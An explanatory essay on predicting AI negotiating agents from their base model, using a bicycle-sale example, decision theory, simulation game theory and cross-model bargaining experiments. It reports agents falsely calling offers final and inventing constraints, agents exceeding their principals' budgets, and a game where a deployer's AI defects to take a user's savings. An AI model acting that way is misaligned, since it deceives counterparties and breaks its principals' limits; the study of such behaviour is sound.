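# Whether knowing an AI agent's base model is enough to predict its choices in negotiation and trade

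## What an AI negotiator consists of, and what it means to predict it

An AI negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains with another party on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. Recent agents run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart has deployed agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. On the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, an agent named FishBargain haggles for individual sellers.

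A firm that wants such an agent usually starts with a released model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and adds instructions, tools and settings. The released model is the agent's base model, the additions are its configuration, and whoever makes them is the deployer. Agents with very different principals therefore often share a base model, and the other side may learn which model an agent uses. It is unclear how well the other side can then predict what the agent will offer, accept or refuse.

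Suppose two people each send an AI agent to buy a used bicycle. Both agents run on the same base model, but one has instructions to pay at most $60 and the other at most $100. Economists call such a limit the buyer's reservation price. If a seller asks $75, the agent with the $100 limit can accept, and the agent with the $60 limit cannot if it follows its instructions. Knowing the base model is therefore not enough to predict whether there will be a deal at that price. It may still help predict how low the agents' first offers are, how quickly they raise them, or whether they reveal their limits.

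Something close to this happened in December 2025, when Anthropic let Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 employees without human intervention. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces one exchange in which a buyer's agent said it could spend up to $100 on a bike. A seller's agent offered an old folding bike for about $75, the buyer's agent countered at $55, and they agreed on $65 after the seller's agent proposed it. With a limit of $60, the same buyer's agent could still have countered at $55, and would have had to act differently only when offered the bike at $65.

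### The base model and its names

The base model supplies the habits an agent brings to any bargain, including how well it does the arithmetic, how readily it concedes, and how closely it follows instructions. Engineers use the term in two senses. In the narrower sense, a base model has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word of a text. Claude is not a base model in this sense, because Anthropic has trained it further to be a helpful assistant, and Anthropic's *Glossary* describes it as "not a bare language model". In the wider sense, which is the relevant one here, a base model is whatever released model a customer starts from. AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and OpenAI both use the term this way. OpenAI, for example, retires customers' retrained models on the same schedule as "their underlying base models".

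A forecaster also needs to know the exact version of the model, which everyday names can leave unclear. The GPT-5.2 generation includes a general model, a chat version and a "pro" version that uses more computing on each problem, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* directs customers who want a smaller model to GPT-5 mini. A seller who hears that the buyer "uses Claude Opus" knows only the product line, which includes both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. The version a short name refers to can also change. Anthropic warns its business customers that the name "opus" in Claude Code, its programming tool, selects the latest version unless the deployer pins an older one.

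A full model ID identifies a model more reliably than a name does. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights behind an ID (the numbers set by training) unchanged, though it acknowledges that updates to the surrounding software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. One model can also have two names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 system prompt (2026).

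### What the deployer adds

Fine-tuning, further training that alters a model's weights, is the deepest change a deployer can make. A dealer who fine-tuned a model on transcripts of hard haggling might get a buyer that made lower opening offers whatever limit it was given, and the conversation would not necessarily reveal the retraining. How often a forecaster has to consider this depends on the provider. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning on its own programming interface (API), the channel through which outside developers reach its models. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop existing customers from starting new jobs. Anyone can download the weights of open models and retrain them, and Microsoft offers fine-tuning of several on its cloud, including Llama-3.3-70B and a Qwen model.

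Retraining can hide which base model a product uses. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without disclosing that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the origin after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), and a Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. The extra training made Composer 2 score differently on benchmarks from the public Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), so anyone who had studied the public model would have studied a similar model rather than the product itself.

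The $60 and the $100 are part of the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Liang and Xu describe the prompt as the agent's mandate. It can include goals, limits, private facts and a speaking style. For Project Deal, Claude interviewed each participant for under ten minutes about goods, prices and wishes, and the answers went into a custom system prompt. One participant wanted to come across as nice and "not a haggler". Another asked for lowball opening bids. The bicycle buyer asked for and got an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck.

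The other side notices the cowboy persona at once, but it learns the limit only if the agent reveals it, as this one did. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own Claude apps, but according to its *System Prompts*, these do not apply to the API. Even the principal may not know how the agent is set up. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a legal analysis by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that an ordinary user cannot see or change the agent's weights, the developer's system prompt, the tools or the safety filters.

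Around the model sits the scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory or planning steps. A scaffold might let the bicycle buyer look up what ten-year-old folding bikes usually cost. It might also overrule the model, for example by blocking any purchase above $60. Commercial procurement systems have such controls, including approval rules and human sign-off, but Liang and Xu deliberately left them out of their experiments so that they could distinguish the model's competence from the software's. Reasoning effort is a simpler setting that governs how much the model works through privately before it replies. Its default can change between models, so a deployer who never sets it may still get a different level after switching. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that leaves effort unset ran at "high" on Claude Opus 5 and runs at "medium" on its successor.

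The conversation so far shapes every later reply, and it is the only layer that both sides can read. The agent may also have private reasoning and tool results that the other side never sees. The configuration can change during the conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 accepts new instructions and new tools mid-conversation, so the buyer's $60 limit could become $80 by the next message. A deployer can also arrange for another model to answer requests that Claude Opus 5.5 declines.

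The last component is chance. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Deployers have less control over temperature than they used to. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature for Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.2 accepts the setting only when reasoning effort is "none". Even on models that allow a temperature of zero, Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs, so nobody, including the deployer, knows the draw in advance.

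### A formula for the agent's choice

Write *m* for the base model, *c* for the configuration, *h* for the conversation so far and *a* for the agent's next act, such as an offer, an acceptance or a refusal. The agent draws its act from the distribution

P(a | m, c, h)

which reads "the probability of *a*, given *m*, *c* and *h*". Fine-tuning, system prompt, scaffold and sampling settings all sit inside *c*. An act can take many wordings. "Deal at $65" and "$65 it is!" are the same acceptance, and its probability is the sum over all the texts that amount to it, which makes acts easier to forecast than sentences.

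Someone who knows only the model lacks *c*, and has to average over the configurations that the agent might have, each weighted by how likely it is:

P(a | m, h) = Σ_c P(c | m, h) × P(a | m, c, h)

In an example with invented figures, the seller proposes $70. An agent with the $100 limit accepts such a proposal 80% of the time, and an agent with the $60 limit accepts it 2% of the time, by mistake. If the seller thinks the two limits are equally likely, the forecast probability of acceptance is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41. This forecast is correct given what the seller knows, but neither agent accepts 41% of the time.

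The weights in the sum depend on *h* because what an agent has already written is evidence about its instructions. Suppose the buyer's last message was that it could go no higher than $58. If agents with the $60 limit write this in 30% of such conversations and agents with the $100 limit, bluffing, write it in 10%, then the odds on the lower limit rise to three to one, and the forecast for $70 drops to 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.80, or about 22%. A seller who knows the base model can better estimate how an agent with a given limit responds and how often this model bluffs, and therefore how strong the message is as evidence. The starting guess about the limits has to come from elsewhere, for instance from what people usually pay for old folding bikes.

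### Four targets of prediction

"Predicting the agent" can mean several things, and a study that succeeds at one of them may say little about the rest.

| Target | A forecast about the bicycle buyers |
|---|---|
| Average outcome over many deals | Buyers on this model pay $65 on average |
| Direction of lean | Under the same instructions, buyers on this model pay less than buyers on that one |
| Probability of each reply | At $70 this buyer accepts with probability 41%, counters with 50% and walks away with 9% |
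| Exact next choice | This buyer will now counter at $62 |

A forecast can match the average price exactly and still be wrong about every deal. For example, if agents with the $60 limit always settle at $55, agents with the $100 limit always settle at $75, and the two are equally common, the mean price is $65. A forecaster who predicts $65 for each deal will be off by $10 every time.

The direction of a model's lean can be consistent even when its prices are unknown, because the lean is a comparison with another model. Suppose buyers on a rival model settle $3 higher under each limit, at $58 and $78 instead of $55 and $75. The rival's buyers then always pay more when both models have the same instructions. But if one buyer is drawn at random from each model, without knowing their limits, the rival's buyer pays less in one pairing out of four, $58 against $75. The wider the spread of instructions,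 the less a lean of a few dollars helps predict any one deal.

The formula gives at most the probability of each reply, which doesn't make the next choice certain. A forecaster who knows the probabilities in the table exactly and always predicts the most likely reply will be right half the time. A forecaster can also be highly accurate while knowing little about the buyer. Anyone who predicts that a buyer with a $60 limit will refuse to pay $95 for the bike will nearly always be right, even with no idea how that buyer would respond at $59. And because a negotiation involves many replies, a small error about how often the buyer concedes at each step can grow into a large error about the final price.

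Designers of negotiating programs already split the task along similar lines. *ChargingBoul* (2025), an automated negotiator, has one component that estimates its opponent's preferences from how often particular terms appear in the opponent's bids, and it deals separately with the opponent's bidding strategy. A seller may learn that a buyer cares more about the brakes than the colour and still not know when the buyer will raise its offer.

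### Running a copy of the other side

Knowing the base model is useful in practice because, unlike a human negotiator, the model is available to rehearse with. A bicycle seller who learns which model the buyer's agent runs on can simulate that agent by opening an account with the same provider and writing a plausible buyer's prompt. The seller can then try a $70 proposal on the simulated buyer a hundred times before making the real one.

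Researchers already build forecasting steps of this kind into agents, though the model that plays the opponent need not be the one the opponent runs on. In *EpiAgent* (2026), the agent gives a model the recent messages, the past offers, its own planned move and a belief about the opponent (say, a patient seller who hopes for $80 and would settle for $60), and asks for the most likely reply. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) has a model summarise the opponent's behaviour so far and then reply as the opponent. Its prompt tells the model, when uncertain, to "be optimistic and assume the best outcome" for the side it is helping. That may be useful for planning, but a seller who wants an unbiased estimate of whether the buyer will accept $70 should leave the line out.

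An opponent cannot always run a copy of the agent's model. Only approved organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1, and a privately fine-tuned model is normally unavailable to opponents. OpenAI will shut GPT-5 mini down on December 11, 2026, but says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Their counterparties would then have no copy to test against. Where a copy is available, the seller still has to write the missing system prompt. A sensible approach is to run the copy with several price limits, including $60 and $100, and weight the results by how likely each limit seems.

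## What theory says about the accuracy and value of a prediction

A seller will get some forecasts about a buyer's agent wrong, no matter how many copies of the agent the seller runs. The facts a forecaster has about the agent determine the highest accuracy the forecaster can reach. A short calculation shows how much of the gap between that and perfect accuracy comes from not knowing the agent's instructions.

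### The highest accuracy a forecaster can reach

A forecaster who must predict a single action does best to pick the most likely one, given what they know. The prediction is then right as often as the agent takes that action.

As an invented example, suppose a seller offers the bicycle at $80 to many buyers whose agents all run on the same base model. 60% of the buyers have the $60 limit, and their agents refuse the offer 95% of the time. The other 40% have the $100 limit, and their agents refuse 10% of the time. Someone who knows only the model puts the probability of refusal at 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61, so their best guess is that every buyer will refuse, which is right 61% of the time. Someone who also knows each buyer's limit predicts that the $60 buyers will refuse and the $100 buyers will accept, and is right with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.93. The other 7% of predictions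 are wrong because of the random draw.

| What the forecaster knows | Best guess | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Every buyer refuses | 61% |
| Base model and limit | $60 buyers refuse, $100 buyers accept | 93% |
| Base model, limit and random draw | Whatever the draw produces | 100% |

In the notation of the previous section,

max_a P(a | m, h) ≤ Σ_c P(c | m, h) × max_a P(a | m, c, h) ≤ 1

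The left side is the best accuracy from the model and the conversation, and the middle is the best accuracy when the forecaster also knows the configuration. The middle can't be smaller, because a forecaster who learns the configuration can ignore it and keep the old guess. It is larger only if some configurations change the best guess. At a price of $150, for example, both kinds of buyer would almost always refuse, so knowing their limits would barely improve accuracy.

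The 61% depends on the buyers' limits as well as on the model. If 95% of the buyers had the $60 limit, the same model with the same habits would refuse $80 about 91% of the time, and a forecaster who knew only the model could be right that often by always predicting refusal. High accuracy from the model alone may therefore just mean that the agents in a study had similar instructions.

In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) define irreducible error as the error that remains after the best possible use of the known facts. They point out that 55% accuracy would be impressive for predicting stock movements from past returns but terrible for predicting the movement of the Earth. They therefore measure how much of the gap between a naive guess and the best achievable forecast a theory closes. A leading theory of how people value lotteries closed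 95% of the gap, while the best model they tried of how people imitate random sequences closed only 24%. For the bicycle buyers, a coin flip is right 50% of the time, and someone who knows the limit can be right at most 93% of the time. The forecaster who knows only the model closes 11 of those 43 points, or about 26% of the gap.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the ceiling by collecting many observations of each combination of facts and finding the best prediction for each. Running a copy repeatedly on one prompt gives the same kind of estimate for that prompt, and researchers have used this method to measure how much real models vary from run to run.

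Many studies report variance shares instead of accuracy. If a refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, the variance across the bicycle buyers is 0.61 × 0.39, or about 0.238. The difference between the two limits contributes 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.10)², or about 0.173, which is 73% of the total. The random draw contributes the other 27%. The base model's share is zero only because every buyer in the example uses the same one. The base model still matters a great deal, since it determines that agents with a $60 limit refuse 95% of the time rather than, say, 70%.

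### What it is worth to know the limit

A more accurate forecast earns the seller more money only if it changes what the seller does. Suppose agents now obey their limits exactly and the seller has no costs. A price of $60 sells to everyone and earns $60 per buyer. A price of $100 sells to 40% of buyers and earns an average of $40 per buyer, and any price in between sells to the same 40% for less. The best single price is therefore $60. A seller who knows each buyer's limit can charge exactly that, either $60 or $100, and earn an average of 0.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $100 = $76 per buyer.

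Knowing the limit is thus worth $16 per buyer, all of it from buyers with the $100 limit, who would otherwise have kept $40 each. This knowledge can also lead to more sales. If 70% of buyers had the $100 limit, a seller with one price would charge $100, earn an average of $70 per buyer and lose the other 30% of buyers. Knowing the limits would raise the average to $88, and the extra $18 would come entirely from sales to that 30%.

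If the seller has only an unreliable tip about each buyer's limit, the tip's value depends on how often it is right. With the original 60/40 split and a tip that is right with probability *x* for either kind of buyer, a seller who charges $100 when the tip indicates the higher limit and $60 otherwise earns an average of 24 + 52*x* dollars per buyer. This exceeds the $60 earned by charging everyone $60 only if *x* is above about 69%. A tip that is right 80% of the time is therefore worth $5.60 per buyer, while one that is right 65% of the time is worth nothing, because the seller would earn more by ignoring it.

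Knowing the base model adds nothing to the seller's earnings in this example, because perfectly obedient agents respond the same way whatever their base model. It can help when agents stray from their limits, but they would have to do so often. Even if agents with the $100 limit always accepted $80, those with the $60 limit would have to accept it more than 58% of the time for a flat price of $80 to earn more than $60.

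### Newcomb's problem

Prediction can also matter to the agent being predicted. If the seller's terms depend on a forecast of what the buyer's agent will do, should the agent take that into account? Philosophers have studied a stark version of this question since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb.

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

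Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever choice you make, taking one box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value once *p* exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives the general threshold as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the smaller prize divided by the larger. With $20 in the transparent box and $40 at stake in the other, the threshold would be 75%.

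Accuracy in Lewis's formula is the average of two figures, the accuracy when you choose one way and the accuracy when you choose the other, rather than the overall share of correct forecasts. The forecaster who knows only the bicycle buyers' model therefore does no better than chance, since "every buyer refuses" is right about all the refusals and wrong about all the acceptances. Running a copy with a limit picked at random in the right proportions doesn't help either. The copy refuses 61% of the time whatever the real buyer does, so it matches 61% of refusals and 39% of acceptances, which also averages 50%. The forecaster who knows each buyer's limit scores about 93%.

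However, Lewis defines reliability by what the person choosing believes, and an agent may not know how its own base model tends to behave. Suppose it thinks that agents like itself refuse either 90% or 10% of the time and considers both equally likely. If it then refuses, the higher figure becomes more likely, and the probability that a copy would also refuse rises from 50% to 82%. An agent's choice can therefore be evidence about a prediction based only on its model. Lewis calls simulation the predictive process "par excellence" and argues that even a poor replica can be reliable enough to create Newcomb's problem. Another person in the same predicament can serve as a replica, which is why he regards the Prisoner's Dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side. Two negotiating agents on the same base model could serve as replicas of each other in a similar way.

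Causal decision theorists reply that you should take both boxes however accurate the predictor is, because the million is already there or it isn't, and your choice can't change that. If the probability that it is there is *q*, one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and both are worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth more whatever *q* is. Lewis would take both boxes "no matter how reliable" the predictor. Some philosophers think a perfect predictor would make one box the obvious choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* rejects this because someone who takes one box would still have done better by taking both. According to an abstract in PhilPapers' *causal decision theory*, Arif Ahmed thinks the intuition that infallibility makes a difference is a cognitive illusion.

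The usual objection to taking both boxes is that people who take one end up richer. With a predictor that is 90% accurate, they average $900,000, against $101,000 for those who take both. Causal decision theorists answer that this unusual problem rewards irrational choices. They can also accept that, before the predictor makes its forecast, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because that disposition influences the forecast (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

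An AI agent's deployer can create such a disposition by writing it into the system prompt. This works if the predictor reads the prompt or simulates the agent with it. A predictor who knows only the base model will make the same forecast whatever the deployer writes, so on causal reasoning the deployer gains nothing by adding the disposition.

### When one side can pay to simulate the other

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, which follows a fixed rule, a seller can decide whether a forecast is worthwhile, and the buyer can anticipate that decision. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds this choice to ordinary two-player games. One player may give up a fixed amount of payoff to simulate the other. The simulation shows exactly what the other player will do, including the result of any random draw, and the first player then makes the best response.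 The other player either doesn't find out whether a simulation took place or can't react to it.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, it makes $50,000 in profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to defect and take the whole $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see which it will do. The table gives Alice's gain and then Bobble's, in thousands of dollars.

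| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate Bobble, Bobble gains more by defecting whenever she trusts it, so she walks out and neither earns anything. Giving Alice the option to simulate wouldn't make Bobble cooperate every time. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would skip the $7,000 simulation and trust it without checking, and Bobble would then gain more by defecting.

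The two can nevertheless settle into a Nash equilibrium in which both randomise and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Alice is indifferent between checking and trusting blindly when the average loss she avoids by checking equals the $7,000 cost of doing so. Bobble's defection would lose her $100,000, so this happens when Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble is indifferent when defecting earns it the same $25,000 on average as cooperating. Defecting earns it $150,000 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she checks, so she must trust blindly one time in six. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. The equilibrium in which Alice walks out also remains, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

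In this equilibrium, Alice checks five times in six however much a check costs, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. A cheaper check instead makes Bobble defect less often, and the rate of defection would fall to 1% if a check cost $1,000. If a check cost more than $20,000, Alice would do better to walk out.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that the improvement extends to a broad class of games in which lack of trust is the only obstacle, roughly those where both players would do better if the second could commit to an action in advance. If simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, and ties among the first player's best responses don't affect the second player, there is an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both than any equilibrium without it.

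Haggling over a price, by contrast, is often a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that simulation in such games can only help the player who simulates, at the other's expense. In the bicycle example, the seller's extra $16 came from the buyer. In other games, simulation can hurt both sides. In one of their examples, two business partners would profit from a joint project, but one of them could simulate the other's choice of password and steal the money. The other expects this and refuses to take part.

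### When the simulated agent can randomise privately

No one can expect to predict exactly what a language model will do next if it samples its replies. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, therefore study a weaker form of simulation, which reveals the probabilities of the other player's actions but not which action is drawn. In their example, a robot plays rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. An opponent who can foresee the robot's draw wins every time, but learning only the probabilities gives no advantage.

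The weaker form no longer makes cooperation possible in the basic trust game. In this version, Bob sends Alice a robot with an investment proposal. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each gains $20,000. If it defects, Bob gains $100,000 at her expense. For $2,000, Alice can check how often the robot cooperates. Suppose Bob planned to send a robot that always cooperates. He could instead send one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would check it and still expect to gain by trusting it. The same reasoning leads him to lower the rate to 100/120, or 83.3%, where her expected gain from trust is zero. Alice then has no reason to pay for the check, and without it Bob does best by sending a robot that always defects. Alice therefore declines the proposal, as she would if she couldn't simulate the robot.

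Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice can also trust the robot partially, at lower stakes. Suppose partial trust earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and lets it take only $25,000 from her if it defects. Alice now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88%. Bob has a reason to send a robot that cooperates that often, because he earns more from full trust than from partial trust. That rate also gives Alice an expected gain of almost $5,900, enough to cover the cost of checking. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates 88% of the time and sometimes one that always defects, while Alice either checks or gives partial trust without checking. The payoffs imply that Bob sends the robot that always defects 8% of the time, and that Alice and Bob gain about $3,400 and $17,200 on average.

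The value of a prediction also depends on the order of moves. Kovařík and colleagues consider games in which the simulated player sees the other player's move before replying, and never picks a reply when another would be better for both. In these games, letting the other player learn the probabilities of each reply adds no equilibrium that is better for both. A buyer's agent that answers a posted price also moves second, but the theorem covers only one move and one reply, and the researchers leave longer games to future work.

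However, private randomness sometimes helps. The business partner can generate the password at random, and a simulation that reveals only probabilities won't expose it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether this kind of simulation improves a game is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known for all cases.

### What fails when the seller knows only the base model

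The 2024 model drops the assumption that a simulation reveals the random draw, but both models assume that the simulation covers the whole agent. Alice examines the same AI or robot that she will deal with, including its owner's instructions. Kovařík and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their 2023 work, along with the risk that the other party supplies fake code or changes the agent afterwards. The simulator in the 2024 model learns P(a | m, c, h), but someone who knows only the base model does not know *c*.

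In the trust game, Bobble's decision to cooperate or defect is an instruction to its AI. If Alice runs the same base model without that instruction, she sees the same behaviour whichever choice Bobble has made. The test is worth nothing to her, so she won't pay $7,000 for it, and she walks out.

A partial simulation might still catch some defections. Suppose Alice tries the model with several plausible prompts and recognises a defecting AI with probability *t*, but never mistakes a cooperating AI for a defecting one. Even if she checks every time, Bobble expects $150,000 × (1 − *t*) from defecting, compared with $25,000 from cooperating. At these stakes, the test can sustain cooperation only if *t* is at least 5/6, or about 83%.

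*Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) also models the simulation of a party with private information, but it assumes that this difficulty doesn't arise. A seller knows the quality of a product and wants to persuade a buyer whose beliefs and tastes are partly hidden. Before deciding what to reveal, the seller may put a limited number of questions to an oracle, which answers as the buyer would. The paper gives an efficient method for choosing the questions and the message so that the seller does almost as well as possible. With perfectly obedient bicycle buyers, one question to such an oracle would be enough for the seller to collect the full $76 on average, because a buyer who would accept $80 must have a limit of $100.

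The oracle can do this because Harris and colleagues assume it has the buyer's private information. A copy of the base model has only the limit that the seller typed into its prompt, so the seller can't learn anything about the real buyer's limit from its answer about $80.

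## Experiments that keep the instructions and change the model

Unlike the seller, researchers can write the agents' prompts and give the same prompts to several models. Any consistent difference in the results then comes from the models. Recent experiments of this kind cover supply contracts, consumer goods and a house.

### One contract, nine models

In the most detailed of these experiments, Liang and Xu had AI agents negotiate a supply contract. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it to consumers for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether consumers want about 80 units or about 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. If demand is high and the buyer orders 80 units, the two sides have an expected gain of about $2,160 to divide. If demand is low and it orders 40, they have about $960. The agents take turns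 sending a proposal and a message, and earn nothing if they fail to agree within ten rounds.

Each round that passes lowers a deal's value by 10% for a side with a "patience" of 0.9 and by 60% for a side with a patience of 0.4. The prompts give both agents both patience figures and the formulas for profit. They also instruct each agent to refuse any contract that would lose it money, but they contain no advice on what to offer.

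Liang and Xu created 16 versions of the game by varying whether demand was high or low, which side moved first, and which of four pairs of patience settings the two sides had. They tested nine models, taking a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each model played every version against itself (self-play) 15 times at a temperature of 1.0, which produced 2,160 of the study's 9,840 negotiations. The table gives the buyer's average share of the gain.

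| Provider | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 38% | GPT-5-mini: 42% | GPT-4o-mini: 40% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini-3-Pro: 54% | Gemini-3-Flash: 51% | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 44% | 50% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91% | Qwen3-32B: 67% | Qwen2.5-14B: 53% | 70% |

The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, so a forecaster who predicts agreement will nearly always be right without knowing the model. The division of the gain, however, varied with the model. When GPT-5.2 played both sides, the buyer earned $607 on average and the seller $926. When Qwen3-Max played both sides under the same prompts, the buyer earned $1,405 and the seller $131.

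The three providers come in the same order in every tier, but knowing only the provider is a poor way to predict a model's result. Alibaba's models range from 53% to 91%, and the lowest is much closer to Gemini-3-Pro than to Qwen3-Max. Liang and Xu suggest training data, reward criteria and safety tuning as possible causes of the differences, but their experiment can't separate them.

Buyers played by the three flagship models averaged 61% of the gain, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single deal from the average) of 30 percentage points. The published averages imply that differences between the three models account for about 57% of the variance. A forecaster who knows which of the three is playing therefore has a typical error of about 20 points instead of 30. Across all nine models, knowing the name reduces the error only from about 36 points to 32. Both comparisons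 favor the forecaster, because in self-play the name identifies both negotiators.

The agents' messages can help too. When the buyer moved first, it asked for an average of 78 units if demand was high and 42 if demand was low, so its opening offer was a strong clue to its private information. A language model compared each message with the agent's private reasoning and found false claims that an offer was final in about 1.2% of turns by OpenAI's models and at most 0.3% by Google's and Alibaba's. Buyers invented constraints more often, in 6% of turns for OpenAI's models, 8% for Google's and 12% for Alibaba's. Nobody checked these labels against human judgment, so the rates are rough. The bicycle seller would need figures like these to judge a message such as "I can't go above $58".

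### Whether agents obey their limits

Every prompt told the agent to refuse a losing contract, but how often agents did so depended heavily on the model. At least one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of agreements between baseline models, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for flagships. Nearly all of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini, where 36% of agreements lost money for someone, and Qwen2.5-14B, where 20% did. They are the only two of the nine models that are not reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only reasoning model in the baseline tier, had a rate of 2.9%.

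Most of the losses came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. One buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units, which it could expect to resell for about $2,161, and reasoned that this left "a small profit margin". *PieArena* (2026) also finds that models differ in how accurately they calculate and how well they follow instructions.

GPT-5.2 agents respected their limits every time in self-play, while buyers on GPT-4o-mini broke theirs in about a third of agreements. Of all the behaviors a model's name might predict, these models differ most in whether they obey a clear limit.

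Agents that shop for consumers also break their limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models bargain over vehicles, electronics and real estate. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget that ranged from 20% below wholesale to 20% above the retail price. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, over 50 products and five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. Some buyers went over budget, and some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published an article about the study, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, which describes a buyer's agent that had $500 for an iPhone and agreed to pay $900.

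A budget can affect how an agent negotiates even when the price is well below the limit. All the buyers had instructions to get the lowest possible price, but those with large budgets compromised sooner and got smaller discounts than those with small budgets. The bicycle buyers with $60 and $100 budgets might therefore behave differently even at $50, which is within both budgets.

### Whether a lean survives a change of setting

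Forecasters can rarely test a model in the exact negotiation they want to predict, so they need to know whether its tendencies carry over to similar ones. Liang and Xu reran the main experiment without messages, so the agents exchanged only numbers. The buyer's share changed by less than four percentage points for each of the three flagships. It changed more for some smaller models, rising from 40% to 64% for GPT-4o-mini and from 42% to 51% for GPT-5-mini, and falling from 51% to 46% for Gemini-3-Flash.

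Liang and Xu write that the order of the providers persists when communication is restricted. This holds for the flagships but not for the simple averages of each provider's three models. Without messages, OpenAI's average rises to 52% and Google's falls to 46%, putting OpenAI ahead of Google.

Another test removed every mention of patience from the prompts. Negotiations lengthened from 3.4 rounds to 4.0, but the providers stayed in the same order and no flagship's share changed by more than two points. GPT-4o-mini was again the exception, as its share rose from 20% to 45%. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high shortened the negotiations but made little difference to the split. The buyer's share fell from 41% to 37%, a change that could be due to chance.

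All of these tests use the same contract game. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a house sale, with four small OpenAI models. The asking price was $240,000, the seller could accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Each model negotiated against itself 100 times, exchanging messages as well as offers. The paper also tests exchanges of offers alone. It then adds six scenarios that give one or both sides a strong or weak bargaining position, for example a seller in a recession who has to sell, or a buyer with young children and no other house in view. It tests these scenarios with and without a description of the house and the prices of similar ones nearby.

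The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars. Where there are two figures, they are the lowest and highest medians across the six scenarios.

| Model | Original sale, messages | Original sale, offers only | Six scenarios, house details | Six scenarios, no details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 to 227.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225 | 225 | 230 to 233.8 | 225 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 226 | 225 to 235 | 225 |
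| GPT-4.1-nano | 228.5 | 228 | 233.8 to 235 | 231 to 235 |

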